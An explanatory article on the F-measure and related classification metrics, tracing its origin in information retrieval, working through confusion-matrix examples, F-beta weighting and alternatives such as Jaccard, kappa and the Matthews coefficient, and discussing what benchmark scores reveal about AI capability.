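# The F-measure and other benchmark metrics: what rising scores show about AI progress and general capability

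## What is a benchmark, and how is a classifier scored?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The items might be photographs to label, arithmetic problems to solve or emails to sort into spam and not spam. The scoring rule, or metric, turns a system's answers into a number, which researchers can use to compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's. The F-measure, a widely used metric, came out of research on document search and has since spread to many other kinds of sorting task. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), benchmark scores influence adoption decisions, research priorities and the wider story of AI progress.

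*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a main funder of early AI. Researchers had promised the agency that machines would translate languages or recognise objects within months or a few years. In 1966 two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers came nowhere near these goals, and the agency had no good way to tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the procedure of stating a concrete problem, publishing data for it, and scoring every entrant on data that no entrant had seen.

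MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is a well-known benchmark of this type. The system must identify the digit in each image, from 0 to 9, and the metric is the share of correct answers. A public leaderboard ranks the entrants. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are usually meant to measure something less tangible than reading digits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to solve grade-school math word problems. The metric is exact match, which means an answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer on file. About 81% of the benchmarks in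 the review used exact match for at least part of their scoring, so a headline score is often the proportion of questions the model got right.

### Training data and test data

Most modern AI systems learn from examples. To build a spam filter, a developer collects emails that people have already labeled as spam or not spam, and an algorithm adjusts the filter until its labels match theirs. These emails are the training data. A high score on them proves little, because a program that merely stored every email with its label would get them all right but could not classify a new one. So developers keep some labeled emails out of training, as test data, and score the finished filter on those.

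A developer can also peek at a test without training on its items. Most systems have adjustable settings, and a developer who tries fifty settings and reports the best test score has fitted the system to that particular test. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) calls this wrong because it overstates how well the system will do on a fresh sample. The chapter recommends adjusting the settings on a separate development set and using the test set only at the end.

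Freiesleben and Zezulka explain when the average error on the test items is a sound estimate of the expected error, which is the average error the system would make over an unlimited supply of new items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test items are independent of the system, are drawn independently from a single source, and are numerous enough, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. It applies only to new items of the same kind, so a filter with an excellent score on office email from 2015 may do badly on text messages.

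The split between training and test data is less clear for language models. A model learns from a vast amount of text, and researchers then test it on problems it wasn't specifically trained to solve. Many benchmarks therefore consist of test items and a metric, with no training set. The test items still must not appear in the training text. Bean and colleagues warn that items reused from older benchmarks or human exams are more likely to appear there.

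### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A classifier assigns each item to one of a set of classes. In the simplest case there are two classes, positive and negative. "Positive" means only that the item belongs to the class someone is looking for, such as tumours or fraudulent payments.

A classifier usually assigns labels in two steps, as *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes. It first uses each item's measured features to compute a score, such as the estimated probability that a patient has cancer. It then labels items with scores above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative. A patient with a score of 0.8 would be labeled negative if the threshold were 0.9, but positive if it were 0.5.

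People choose the threshold in different ways. A clinic with a fixed list of patients can rank them by score and send the top 5% for further tests, so each patient's label depends on the other patients' scores. But a clinic that sees new patients every week can't rank people who haven't arrived yet, so it needs a cut-off that applies to each patient separately.

Once the labels are in, each test item falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive item that the classifier labelled positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive item that it missed. A false positive (FP) is a negative item with a positive label, in other words a false alarm. A true negative (TN) is a negative item that the classifier left alone. The table of the four counts is the confusion matrix. Christen and colleagues give an example with 1,000 test items, of which 300 are really positive. For one classifier,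 which can go by the name of A, the matrix looks like this:

| Classifier A | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really positive | 250 (TP) | 50 (FN) | 300 |
| Really negative | 100 (FP) | 600 (TN) | 700 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are actually positive, here 300 out of 1,000, or 0.30. It depends only on the test set, because changing the classifier or its threshold moves items between the columns of the table but doesn't change the row totals.

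### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy is the share of all items the classifier labelled correctly, or (TP + TN) divided by the total. For A, that is (250 + 600)/1,000 = 0.850.

Precision is the share of items labelled positive that are actually positive, TP/(TP + FP). Classifier A labelled 350 items positive and was right about 250 of them, so its precision is 0.714. Recall is the share of actually positive items that the classifier found, TP/(TP + FN). A found 250 of the 300 positive items, so its recall is 0.833.

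Two more classifiers, B and C, take the same 1,000 items in the example from Christen and colleagues:

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 100 | 50 | 600 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
| B | 195 | 12 | 105 | 688 | 0.883 | 0.942 | 0.650 |
| C | 280 | 148 | 20 | 552 | 0.832 | 0.654 | 0.933 |

B raises only 12 false alarms but misses 105 of the 300 positives. C misses only 20 but raises 148 false alarms. B has the highest accuracy, but if the items are patients and the positives have cancer, relying on B would send 105 sick people home. If the positives are spam, B seems the better choice, because a false alarm puts a genuine message in the junk folder.

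The three rows could come from a single classifier whose threshold was lowered twice. Lowering a threshold can only move items from the negative label to the positive one, so true positives and false positives can rise or stay level but never fall. Both counts rise from B to A and again from A to C. If the rows did come from one classifier, the differences between them would reflect the choice of threshold and would not measure how well the underlying scores separate sick people from healthy ones.

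Lowering the threshold never reduces recall. It usually reduces precision, though precision can rise for a stretch if most of the newly flagged items are real positives. How much of one to give up for the other depends on the user. *Evaluation in information retrieval* contrasts people searching the web, who want every result on the first page to be relevant but don't care about seeing every relevant page, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who will read many irrelevant documents to avoid missing a relevant one.

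Accuracy is misleading when positives are rare. *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), includes the case of 1,000 items of which only 10 are positive, a prevalence of 1%. A classifier that labels every item negative is right 990 times, so its accuracy is 0.990, but its recall is zero because it finds none of the positives.

The problem also arises at less extreme prevalence. Baygin and colleagues also work through a classifier on 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. It finds 80 of the positives and raises 90 false alarms, for an accuracy of 0.890. A rule that labelled every case negative would score higher, at 0.900, despite finding no positives. This happens because accuracy counts every case equally, so the large negative class dominates the result. The imbalance is even greater in document search, where more than 99.9% of a collection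 is normally irrelevant to any given query, so a search engine could achieve very high accuracy by returning nothing.

Even on the test with 300 positives in 1,000 examples, labelling everything negative gives an accuracy of 0.700, so A's 0.850 is much less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero.

Precision and recall leave out the true negatives, so many easy negatives can't inflate them. Each is still easy to game by itself. Labelling all 1,000 items positive gives perfect recall, with a precision of 0.300, the prevalence. Labelling only the most certain item positive will probably give perfect precision and a recall close to zero. Researchers therefore usually report both, or combine them into the F-measure, their harmonic mean. For their own review, Bean and colleagues had a language model screen candidate articles, compared its choices with human judgments on a sample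 of 50, and reported an F-measure of 84%.

### One task and many

All of these numbers describe how a system did on certain items under a certain scoring rule. People usually want to know about an ability, such as reading X-rays or reasoning. That requires a test with construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. If construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant to the ability or misleading about it.

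An ability can also be narrow or broad. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes narrow AI as a system built for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying animal species, and general-purpose AI as a system that can perform a variety of tasks. General capability, as used here, is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not prepared for. The definition includes those tasks because a developer could combine a hundred narrow systems to cover a hundred tasks, and the combined system might still be unable to do any others.

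General intelligence is a harder term and has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, so more test results would have done little to settle the dispute.

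Proposed definitions of AGI differ in substance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and deliberately exclude economically valuable specialist know-how. A system could plausibly meet their standard and still fall short of the best human specialists in many jobs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) groups definitions by whether they focus on the number of tasks a system covers, its ability to apply learning to new tasks, a checklist of capabilities, or a single mechanism behind all of these, and finds none of these approaches satisfactory alone. Commercial interest is a further complication. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many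 definitions come from companies whose own models' strengths influence the wording.

General capability is a more modest notion than general intelligence. It comes in degrees, so we can ask whether this year's systems have more of it than last year's without first agreeing on what would count as general intelligence.

Researchers have often treated a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general systems. The position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises this practice on grounds of construct validity. Treating a rising score as progress towards generality requires two inferences. The first is that a higher score means a better system. This can be wrong even on a single task with a fair test. For example, classifier B has the highest accuracy of the three but misses more than a third of the positives. The second is that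 a system that is better at one task is more general. Separating training data from test data does little to support this inference, because it supports conclusions about new items from the same source, while claims about other tasks need their own evidence.

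## How does the F-measure combine precision and recall, and why in that way?

Precision and recall often rank systems in opposite orders, as they do with classifiers A, B and C. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much precision to give up for how much recall, and the F-measure sets that trade-off with a formula. The formula comes from C. J. van Rijsbergen, an information retrieval researcher who wanted a single number for how well a system had searched a document collection.

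### The mismatch between two sets

In the *Evaluation* chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, Van Rijsbergen (1979) starts from the set of documents relevant to a query and the set the system retrieved. Ideally the two sets are identical, so a simple measure of failure is the number of documents that belong to only one of them. This number is FP + FN, where FP is the number of irrelevant documents the system retrieved and FN is the number of relevant ones it missed.

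Ten errors are a lot for a query with twelve relevant documents and very few for a query with ten thousand. Van Rijsbergen therefore divides the mismatch by the sum of the sizes of the two sets. The relevant set has TP + FN members and the retrieved set has TP + FP, which gives

E = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN).

E is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The F-measure is E turned around so that higher is better:

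F = 1 − E = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Classifier A labels 350 items as positive, while 300 items are actually positive, and 150 items belong to only one of these two groups. So E is 150/(300 + 350), or 0.231, and F is 1 − E, or 0.769. The formula leaves out true negatives, which suits document search but causes problems in some other uses.

The same formula is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Since 1/P is (TP + FP)/TP and 1/R is (TP + FN)/TP, their average is (2TP + FP + FN)/(2TP), and the reciprocal of that is F. In terms of P and R, F = 2PR/(P + R).

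The harmonic mean of two numbers is never more than twice the smaller one. Suppose 1% of cases are positive and a classifier labels every case positive. Its precision is 0.01 and its recall is 1, so their ordinary average is 0.505, but F is only 0.020. A developer therefore can't get a good F by maximising one and ignoring the other. Some proposals for scoring general capability use harmonic means for a similar reason.

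### What a user would trade

Van Rijsbergen did not think the argument from sets was enough to justify the formula. We can weigh two objects to find out which is heavier, but we have no instrument for finding out whether a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.6 is better than the reverse. He therefore postulated an ordering of precision and recall pairs and stated every assumption behind it, so that critics could challenge the assumptions one at a time. He took the framework from measurement theory, the mathematical study of when numbers can represent comparisons such as "heavier than".

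The basic assumptions are fairly mild. A user can compare any two pairs of precision and recall, and the comparisons are transitive. Precision and recall also contribute independently, so if raising precision from 0.6 to 0.8 is an improvement at one level of recall, it is an improvement at every level. There are also a few technical conditions on continuity and the consistency of trade-offs. A theorem shows that if all of these hold, adding some rescaling of precision to some rescaling of recall reproduces the user's ordering.

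The theorem leaves the choice of rescaling open. It allows simply adding precision and recall, which amounts to ranking by their ordinary average. To narrow the choice, van Rijsbergen assumed decreasing marginal effectiveness. A user might give up one point of precision for one more point of recall but refuse to make the same trade again, because extra recall is worth less to someone who already has more of it.

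The ordinary average fails this test because a one-point gain in recall always offsets a one-point loss in precision. Under the harmonic mean, a small gain in recall offsets a loss in precision about (P/R)² times as large. A system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 can lose about four points of precision for each point of recall it gains and keep the same F. The rate is one to one when precision and recall are equal, and about a quarter of a point of precision per point of recall when precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.8.

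The harmonic mean therefore meets all the conditions. Van Rijsbergen acknowledged that the model does not lead to a unique measure, and critics have since emphasized this.

### MUC-4 and the name

Van Rijsbergen's chapter calls the measure E, for effectiveness. The name "F-measure" dates from the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4), a 1992 competition in which systems read messages about terrorist incidents and filled in templates with details such as the perpetrator and target. Chinchor explains in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* that the entrants were hard to rank because precision and recall are often equally important yet tend to move in opposite directions.

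The organisers wanted a measure that favoured a balance between precision and recall. A system with 50% precision and 50% recall has an F of 0.50, while one with 80% precision and 20% recall has an F of 0.32, although both have an ordinary average of 50%. Chinchor calls this behaviour "exactly what we want from a single measure" and credits "van Rijsbergen's F-measure".

The 1979 chapter uses the name F for a different function, the general rule for combining rescaled precision with rescaled recall. According to the researcher David D. Lewis, the F-measure got its name when this function was mistaken for the measure's definition. Sasaki reported his account in a 2007 note, which Christen and colleagues quote. Powers (2015), in a hostile review titled *What the F-measure doesn't measure…*, also points out that van Rijsbergen used F for something else.

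The name stuck, and the measure spread far beyond text. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025), Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck estimate that about 10% of papers at CVPR 2025, a major computer vision conference, mention or use the F-measure.

### Giving recall more weight, or less

The version above treats precision and recall alike. The general version, F-beta, has a parameter β for how much more recall counts than precision:

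Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

Setting β to 1 gives the plain F-measure, which is why it is also called F1. As β falls towards 0, the score approaches precision, and as β grows, it approaches recall. MUC-4 reported the scores for β = 0.5, 1 and 2.

The β² in the formula follows from how van Rijsbergen defined importance. A user who gives recall β times the importance of precision values a small gain in either one equally when recall is β times precision. (The chapter prints this ratio inverted, as P/R = β, but differentiating its formula gives R/P = β.) Some people describe F2 as counting recall twice as much as precision, based on that ratio. Others describe it as counting recall four times as much, because each false negative in the formula's denominator counts as much as four false positives.

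The choice of β can decide the ranking, as the three classifiers show:

| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.735 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| B | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.864 | 0.769 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.696 | 0.769 | 0.860 |

All three classifiers have an F1 score of exactly 10/13, although they make very different errors. Christen and colleagues built the example to show this, and conclude that nobody should report an F-measure without the precision and recall behind it. C ranks first and B last when β is 2, and the order reverses when β is 0.5.

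*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a benchmark of security software, shows the same effect with real products. It tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects containing 676 known flaws and 120 pieces of harmless code that look suspicious. The scanners were ranked by F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Kolega.Dev came first with 73.0 out of 100, ahead of the general-purpose language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7. Under F1, however, Sonnet 4.6 led by 60.9 to 52.4.

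The makers of Kolega.Dev also built the benchmark, which they disclose. They argue for F3 on the grounds that an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, while a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. This argument is reasonable for a bank's production system but weaker for a small team that will stop reading the alerts if most are wrong. They published the scanners' output and the scoring code, so a buyer who weighs missed flaws and false alarms differently can recompute the ranking.

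### Dice, Jaccard and F*

F1 is the same formula as the Dice coefficient, which taxonomists use to compare two specimens. They double the number of traits that both specimens have, then divide by the sum of the two specimens' trait counts. Christen and colleagues find the formula easier to justify for comparing specimens than for evaluating classifiers. One can always think of more traits that both specimens lack, so it makes sense to leave those out.

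They also object that F1, unlike precision or recall, isn't the proportion of anything. A simple transformation produces a number that is:

F* = F / (2 − F) = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

F* is the number of items that are both really positive and labelled positive, as a share of the items that are at least one of the two. For classifier A, 400 items are at least one and 250 are both, so its F* is 0.625. B and C have the same F* because they have the same F as A, and F* depends only on F. F* always rises with F, so the two measures rank systems identically on any one test.

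F* is better known as the Jaccard coefficient or, in image recognition, as intersection over union. Van Rijsbergen's chapter already included a measure equal to 1 − F*, credited there to a researcher named Heine.

Powers gives a mathematical reason to prefer Jaccard. Suppose one set contains only document x, another only document y, and a third both. Each single-document set is 1/3 away from the third set when measured by E, but the two single-document sets are 1 away from each other. Going through the third set is therefore shorter than going directly, which is impossible for a true distance. With 1 − F*, the two steps are 1/2 each and add up to the direct distance of 1. This matters for grouping documents by similarity but not for ranking classifiers.

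### F1 for names and for answers

To use F1 on text, a researcher has to decide what counts as an item. When the task is finding names, each whole name usually counts as one. The blog post *f measure versus accuracy* (2007) explains why F1 suits this task better than accuracy, using the sentence "Bill Clinton used to be the president; now it's Bush." The two names are clear, but there is no sensible way to list the things in the sentence that are not names. The post recommends F when the task is to separate X from everything else, and accuracy when it is to separate X from Y.

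Suppose a system marks "Clinton" and "Bush" as names in that sentence. Under a strict rule, a name counts only if the system marks exactly the right words, so "Bush" is a true positive, "Clinton" is a false positive, and the missed "Bill Clinton" is a false negative. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the researcher instead scored each word separately, as part of a name or not, the system would get nine of the ten words right, and a system that found no names would get seven right.

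Under the strict rule, leaving a name out altogether scores better than getting it partly right. A system that marked only "Bush" would have one true positive, one false negative and no false positives, for an F1 of 0.667. Esuli and Sebastiani (2010), who call F1 a favourite measure for extracting information from text, point to an online discussion of name-finding titled "Don't optimize for F1".

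Many tests also ask for the type of each name. In an example from Mississippi State University, a Mr. Sears bought a suit at Sears in Washington yesterday. The answer key has four entries: a person, an organisation, a place and a date. A system that found all four but labelled the shop as a person would get three of its four entries right. Because the key also has four entries, precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.75.

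When scoring answers to questions, the items can be single words. If the reference answer to "Who wrote Frankenstein?" is "Mary Shelley" and a system replies "English novelist Mary Shelley", two of its four words match, so its precision is 0.5. The reply includes both words of the reference answer, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.667. Exact match would score this reply 0. The test's overall score is the average of the scores for all the questions.

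Word overlap measures correctness only roughly, though. The answer "Percy Shelley" names the wrong person, but one of its two words matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A model could raise its average F1 by giving more partly matching answers like this one, without answering any more questions correctly.

### Is the harmonic mean arbitrary?

Christen and colleagues argue that van Rijsbergen's case for the harmonic mean doesn't single it out. The geometric mean, the square root of P × R, also has decreasing marginal effectiveness. Its exchange rate is P/R instead of (P/R)², so the system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 could give up about two points of precision to gain one point of recall, compared with about four under the harmonic mean. In his 1979 argument, van Rijsbergen doesn't explain why a user should accept four rather than two. Powers also notes that the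 geometric mean fits van Rijsbergen's general form.

They also object that F1 weights precision and recall differently for different classifiers. F1 can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average of the two in which the weight on recall is P/(P + R). This weight is 0.592 for B and 0.412 for C, so recall gets more than half the weight in B's score and less than half in C's. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the weights on the counts are fixed: every classifier's score comes from the same formula, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

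The counts also provide a better defence of the harmonic mean than van Rijsbergen had. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) proposes three axioms for any ranking of systems. First, the ranking must come from a consistent ordering, so that adding or removing a third system never swaps two others. Second, no system may rank below one that gets everything wrong or above one that gets everything right. Third, if a hybrid chooses between two systems at random for each item, regardless of what the item is, it must not rank above the better system or below the worse one, since it only ever uses one or the other.

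The mixture axiom sounds harmless, but the arithmetic and geometric means both violate it. Mixing B and C half and half gives, on average, 237.5 true positives, 80 false positives and 62.5 false negatives:

| | Arithmetic mean of P and R | Geometric mean of P and R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.796 | 0.783 | 0.769 |
| C | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.769 |
| Coin-flip mixture of B and C | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.769 |

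On either of the first two means, choosing at random between B and C scores clearly worse than always using B or always using C. On F1 the mixture ties with both, because F1 is one sum of counts divided by another. Mixing two systems averages their numerators and their denominators, so the resulting fraction always lies between the two original ones.

Piérard and colleagues prove that F-beta satisfies all three axioms for every β. That answers the objection about the geometric mean, at least for anyone who accepts the mixture axiom. Accuracy, precision and recall also satisfy the axioms, so the proof doesn't make F1 the only legitimate score, and it doesn't determine which β to use.

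### Which beta is the best compromise?

Piérard and colleagues treat this as a question about rankings. When β is 0, the F-measure ranks a fixed list of systems by precision. As β increases, pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places until the systems are ranked by recall. No pair swaps back, so the successive rankings form a shortest path between the two ends. The best compromise, on their view, is the midpoint of the path, where half of the swaps have happened. One can find it by calculating the value of β² at which each pair swaps and taking the median.

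They apply the method to a medical-imaging competition in which systems use X-ray images to classify brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, as ruptured or unruptured. The leaderboard had 29 entries but only 16 distinct pairs of precision and recall. Changing β produces 44 different rankings of those 16 pairs, and the midpoint is at β = 0.426.

The organisers had ranked the entrants by F2 because finding dangerous aneurysms matters more than avoiding false alarms. But on this leaderboard, every β above 1.508 gives the same order as recall alone, so precision had no influence on the F2 ranking, where β is 2. The organisers presumably didn't intend this, since they chose a score that includes precision. A β of 0.914 would have produced a ranking four-fifths of the way from the precision ranking to the recall ranking.

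F1 is also often far from the midpoint. Piérard and colleagues compared about 60 methods for separating moving objects from the background in 53 videos. The best β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 and lay between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of the videos. When precision and recall ranked two methods differently, F1's order matched the midpoint ranking's about 78% of the time on average, and only 52% of the time on the worst video.

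However, the midpoint is "optimal" only in the sense that it splits the disagreements between precision and recall evenly, which is sensible for someone with no view about which error is worse. A hospital does have a view, and a β of 0.426 gives it no reason to care more about false alarms than about missed aneurysms. The midpoint also depends on who enters the competition. If the organisers recalculated β after each new submission, two earlier entrants could swap places although neither had changed, which is the instability that the first axiom is meant to rule out. They could avoid this by fixing β in advance, based on how bad a miss and a false alarm would be for the people who will use the system. In practice, organisers seldom explain their choice of score. In their earlier work on the axioms, Piérard and colleagues cite a review of 150 biomedical imaging competitions that found a justification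 in only 23% of cases.

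## What does the F-measure leave out, and which metrics include it?

Changing β changes the relative weight of missed positives and false positives, but the formula omits true negatives whatever the value of β. This omission matters less on a single test set, because every negative item is either a true negative or a false positive. F1 counts the false positives and leaves out only the total number of negatives.

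Suppose classifier A screens people for cancer and raises 100 false alarms among 700 healthy people, so a healthy person has a one in seven chance of a false alarm. If the hospital then screens 69,300 more healthy people and A clears them all, that chance falls to one in 700. A now looks like a far better screening test, but its F1 is still 0.769.

The F-measure ignores true negatives, which is appropriate for document search. If a collection gains a million irrelevant pages and the search engine correctly leaves them all out, the user sees the same results as before. But healthy patients care whether a test clears them. Christen and colleagues therefore consider F1 suitable only when the negative class is of no interest.

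F1 also suits record linkage, the task of finding records in two databases that refer to the same person. Hand and Christen point out in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms* that possible pairs grow much faster in number than matches. Two copies of a list of 10,000 people produce 100 million pairs, of which 10,000 match, so a program that links nothing has an accuracy of 99.99%. The number of true negatives is also somewhat arbitrary. Linkage programs save time by comparing only records that share, say, a postcode, and whether the researcher counts the skipped non-matching pairs affects accuracy but not F1.

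Powers argues that some other measure is always better than F1. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) reply in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* that ignoring the negatives is a property of the measure, and that whether it is a shortcoming depends on the user's aims. The linkage example supports their view, but it doesn't justify using F1 on problems where both classes matter, as many researchers do.

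### The score for labelling everything positive

A classifier that labels every item positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, p. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p):

| Prevalence | F1 for labelling everything positive |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Labeling every item positive gives the highest F1 that can be expected from a program that ignores the items' content. If a program labels a random fraction q of a large test set positive, and a fraction p of the items are actually positive, its F1 is about 2pq/(p + q), which is highest when q is 1. An F1 of 0.80 is therefore a strong result if 5% of the items are positive, but if 90% are, it is worse than labeling every item positive. The baseline for A, B and C, with 30% positives, is 0.46.

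Powers came across this problem in programs that label words by part of speech. About 90% of the time, "water" is a noun. A program that always guesses "noun" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.947. A program that uses the context, and correctly recognises 85% of the nouns and 80% of the verbs, has an F1 of only 0.908. According to Powers, developers commonly raised their F-scores by making their systems guess as the first program does.

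The guesser makes fewer mistakes, 100 per thousand words against 155, so it is the better choice for someone who only needs the most likely label. But it can't tell a noun from a verb, so its higher F1 would mislead anyone who took the score as a measure of that ability.

### The same classifier at two prevalences

F1 can also change when the classifier doesn't. Take one that finds 80% of positives and raises a false alarm on 10% of negatives, and test it on two sets of 1,000 items:

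| | 50% positive | 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 10 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
| True negatives | 450 | 855 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

F1 falls by almost half from the first test set to the second, while accuracy rises slightly. If a benchmark's organisers replaced the second test set with the first, every entrant's F1 would probably jump even though no entrant had improved.

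However, a metric that ignored prevalence would hide how many false alerts a user should expect. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the detector's alerts are false. Its F1 of about 0.17 reflects this problem, which matters to whoever has to investigate the alerts.

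*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) suggests reporting the recall for each class, because a user can then estimate precision at any other prevalence. If 1% of items were positive, the classifier in the table would find 8 positives per thousand items and raise 99 false alarms, for a precision of about 7%. The estimate assumes that the items within each class stay the same, so it would fail if, for example, the new patients had earlier and less visible tumours.

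### Weights that depend on the classifier

The objection that F1 weights precision and recall differently for different classifiers goes back to Hand and Christen. In terms of counts, the weight on recall is

(number of real positives) / (number of real positives + number of predicted positives).

The number of real positives in a test is fixed, but the number of predicted positives varies by classifier. Hand and Christen argue that the problem and the user should determine the relative importance of precision and recall, and that it should not change with the method being tested.

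Their remedy is to set each method's threshold so that all the methods predict the same number of positives. The weights are then equal, but F1 becomes redundant. With the numbers of predicted and actual positives both fixed, only the number of true positives can vary, so precision, recall, accuracy and F1 all rank the methods the same way.

The weight F1 gives to a missed positive relative to a false alarm depends on the classifier's score. On a fixed test set, finding one more positive leaves F1 unchanged if it comes with 2/F1 − 1 more false alarms, which is 3 when F1 is 0.5 and about 1.2 when F1 is 0.9. In cancer screening, this relative weight would fall as the software improved, though few hospitals would consider a missed cancer less serious for that reason.

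A, B and C tie because the rate for all three is 1.6 extra false alarms per extra positive found. A finds 55 more positives than B and raises 88 more false alarms, while C finds 30 more positives than A and raises 48 more false alarms.

### Averages of F-measures

Researchers often test a system on several datasets and report its average F1. Powers calls such averages meaningless. Recall is the share of real positives that the system finds, so averaging it across datasets, weighted by their numbers of real positives, gives the recall on the combined data. Precision can be averaged the same way, weighted by the numbers of predicted positives. F1 divides the true positives by the average of the numbers of real and predicted positives, and no actual group of items has that size. Powers describes F1 as relative to a "fictitious intermediate distribution".

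Christen and colleagues make a related distinction between representational and pragmatic measures. A representational measure, such as a person's height, corresponds to something real. Precision is representational because it estimates the probability that an item labelled positive really is positive. A pragmatic measure, such as a student's grade point average, is a useful summary that doesn't correspond to anything real in this way. They classify F1 as pragmatic.

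The distinction can change which system ranks first. If one system has an F1 of 0.60 on each of two datasets and another has 0.90 and 0.28, the first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.59. F* always ranks systems in the same order as F1 on any one dataset, but converting these scores to F* makes the averages 0.43 and 0.49, so the second system ranks higher.

In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) compared leading image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they averaged scores over the types of object, one classifier had a higher F1 than another but a lower Jaccard (another name for F*). An average F1 can still be a reasonable summary, but a narrow lead may result from choosing F1 rather than Jaccard.

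### Metrics that count the negatives

Several common metrics use all four cells of the confusion matrix. Most of them involve specificity, the share of negative items that the classifier labels negative, TN/(TN + FP).

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. It equals the chance that the classifier correctly labels an item drawn at random from one of the two classes, with the class chosen by a coin toss. Informedness, also called Youden's J, is recall + specificity − 1. It is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1.

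Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the accuracy expected by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Here "chance" is the expected accuracy if the classifier's labels were assigned to items at random. Classifier A labels 35% of items positive on a test where 30% are positive, so random labels in that proportion would be right 56% of the time. Its kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.659.

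The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary statistical correlation between the true and predicted labels, with positive coded as 1 and negative as 0:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect classifier scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and guessing scores about 0. These metrics break the tie between the three classifiers, in different ways:

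| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | tie |
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.832 | B, A, C |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.659 | 0.694 | 0.643 | B, A, C |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.669 | B, C, A |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.861 | C, A, B |
| Informedness | 0.690 | 0.633 | 0.722 | C, A, B |

Much of the disagreement comes from how many false alarms each metric treats as equal to one missed positive. Accuracy always counts them equally, one for one. Balanced accuracy uses the ratio of negatives to positives, which here is 700/300, or about 2.3 false alarms per missed positive. The three classifiers tie when the ratio is 1.6, and B scores best below that and C above it.

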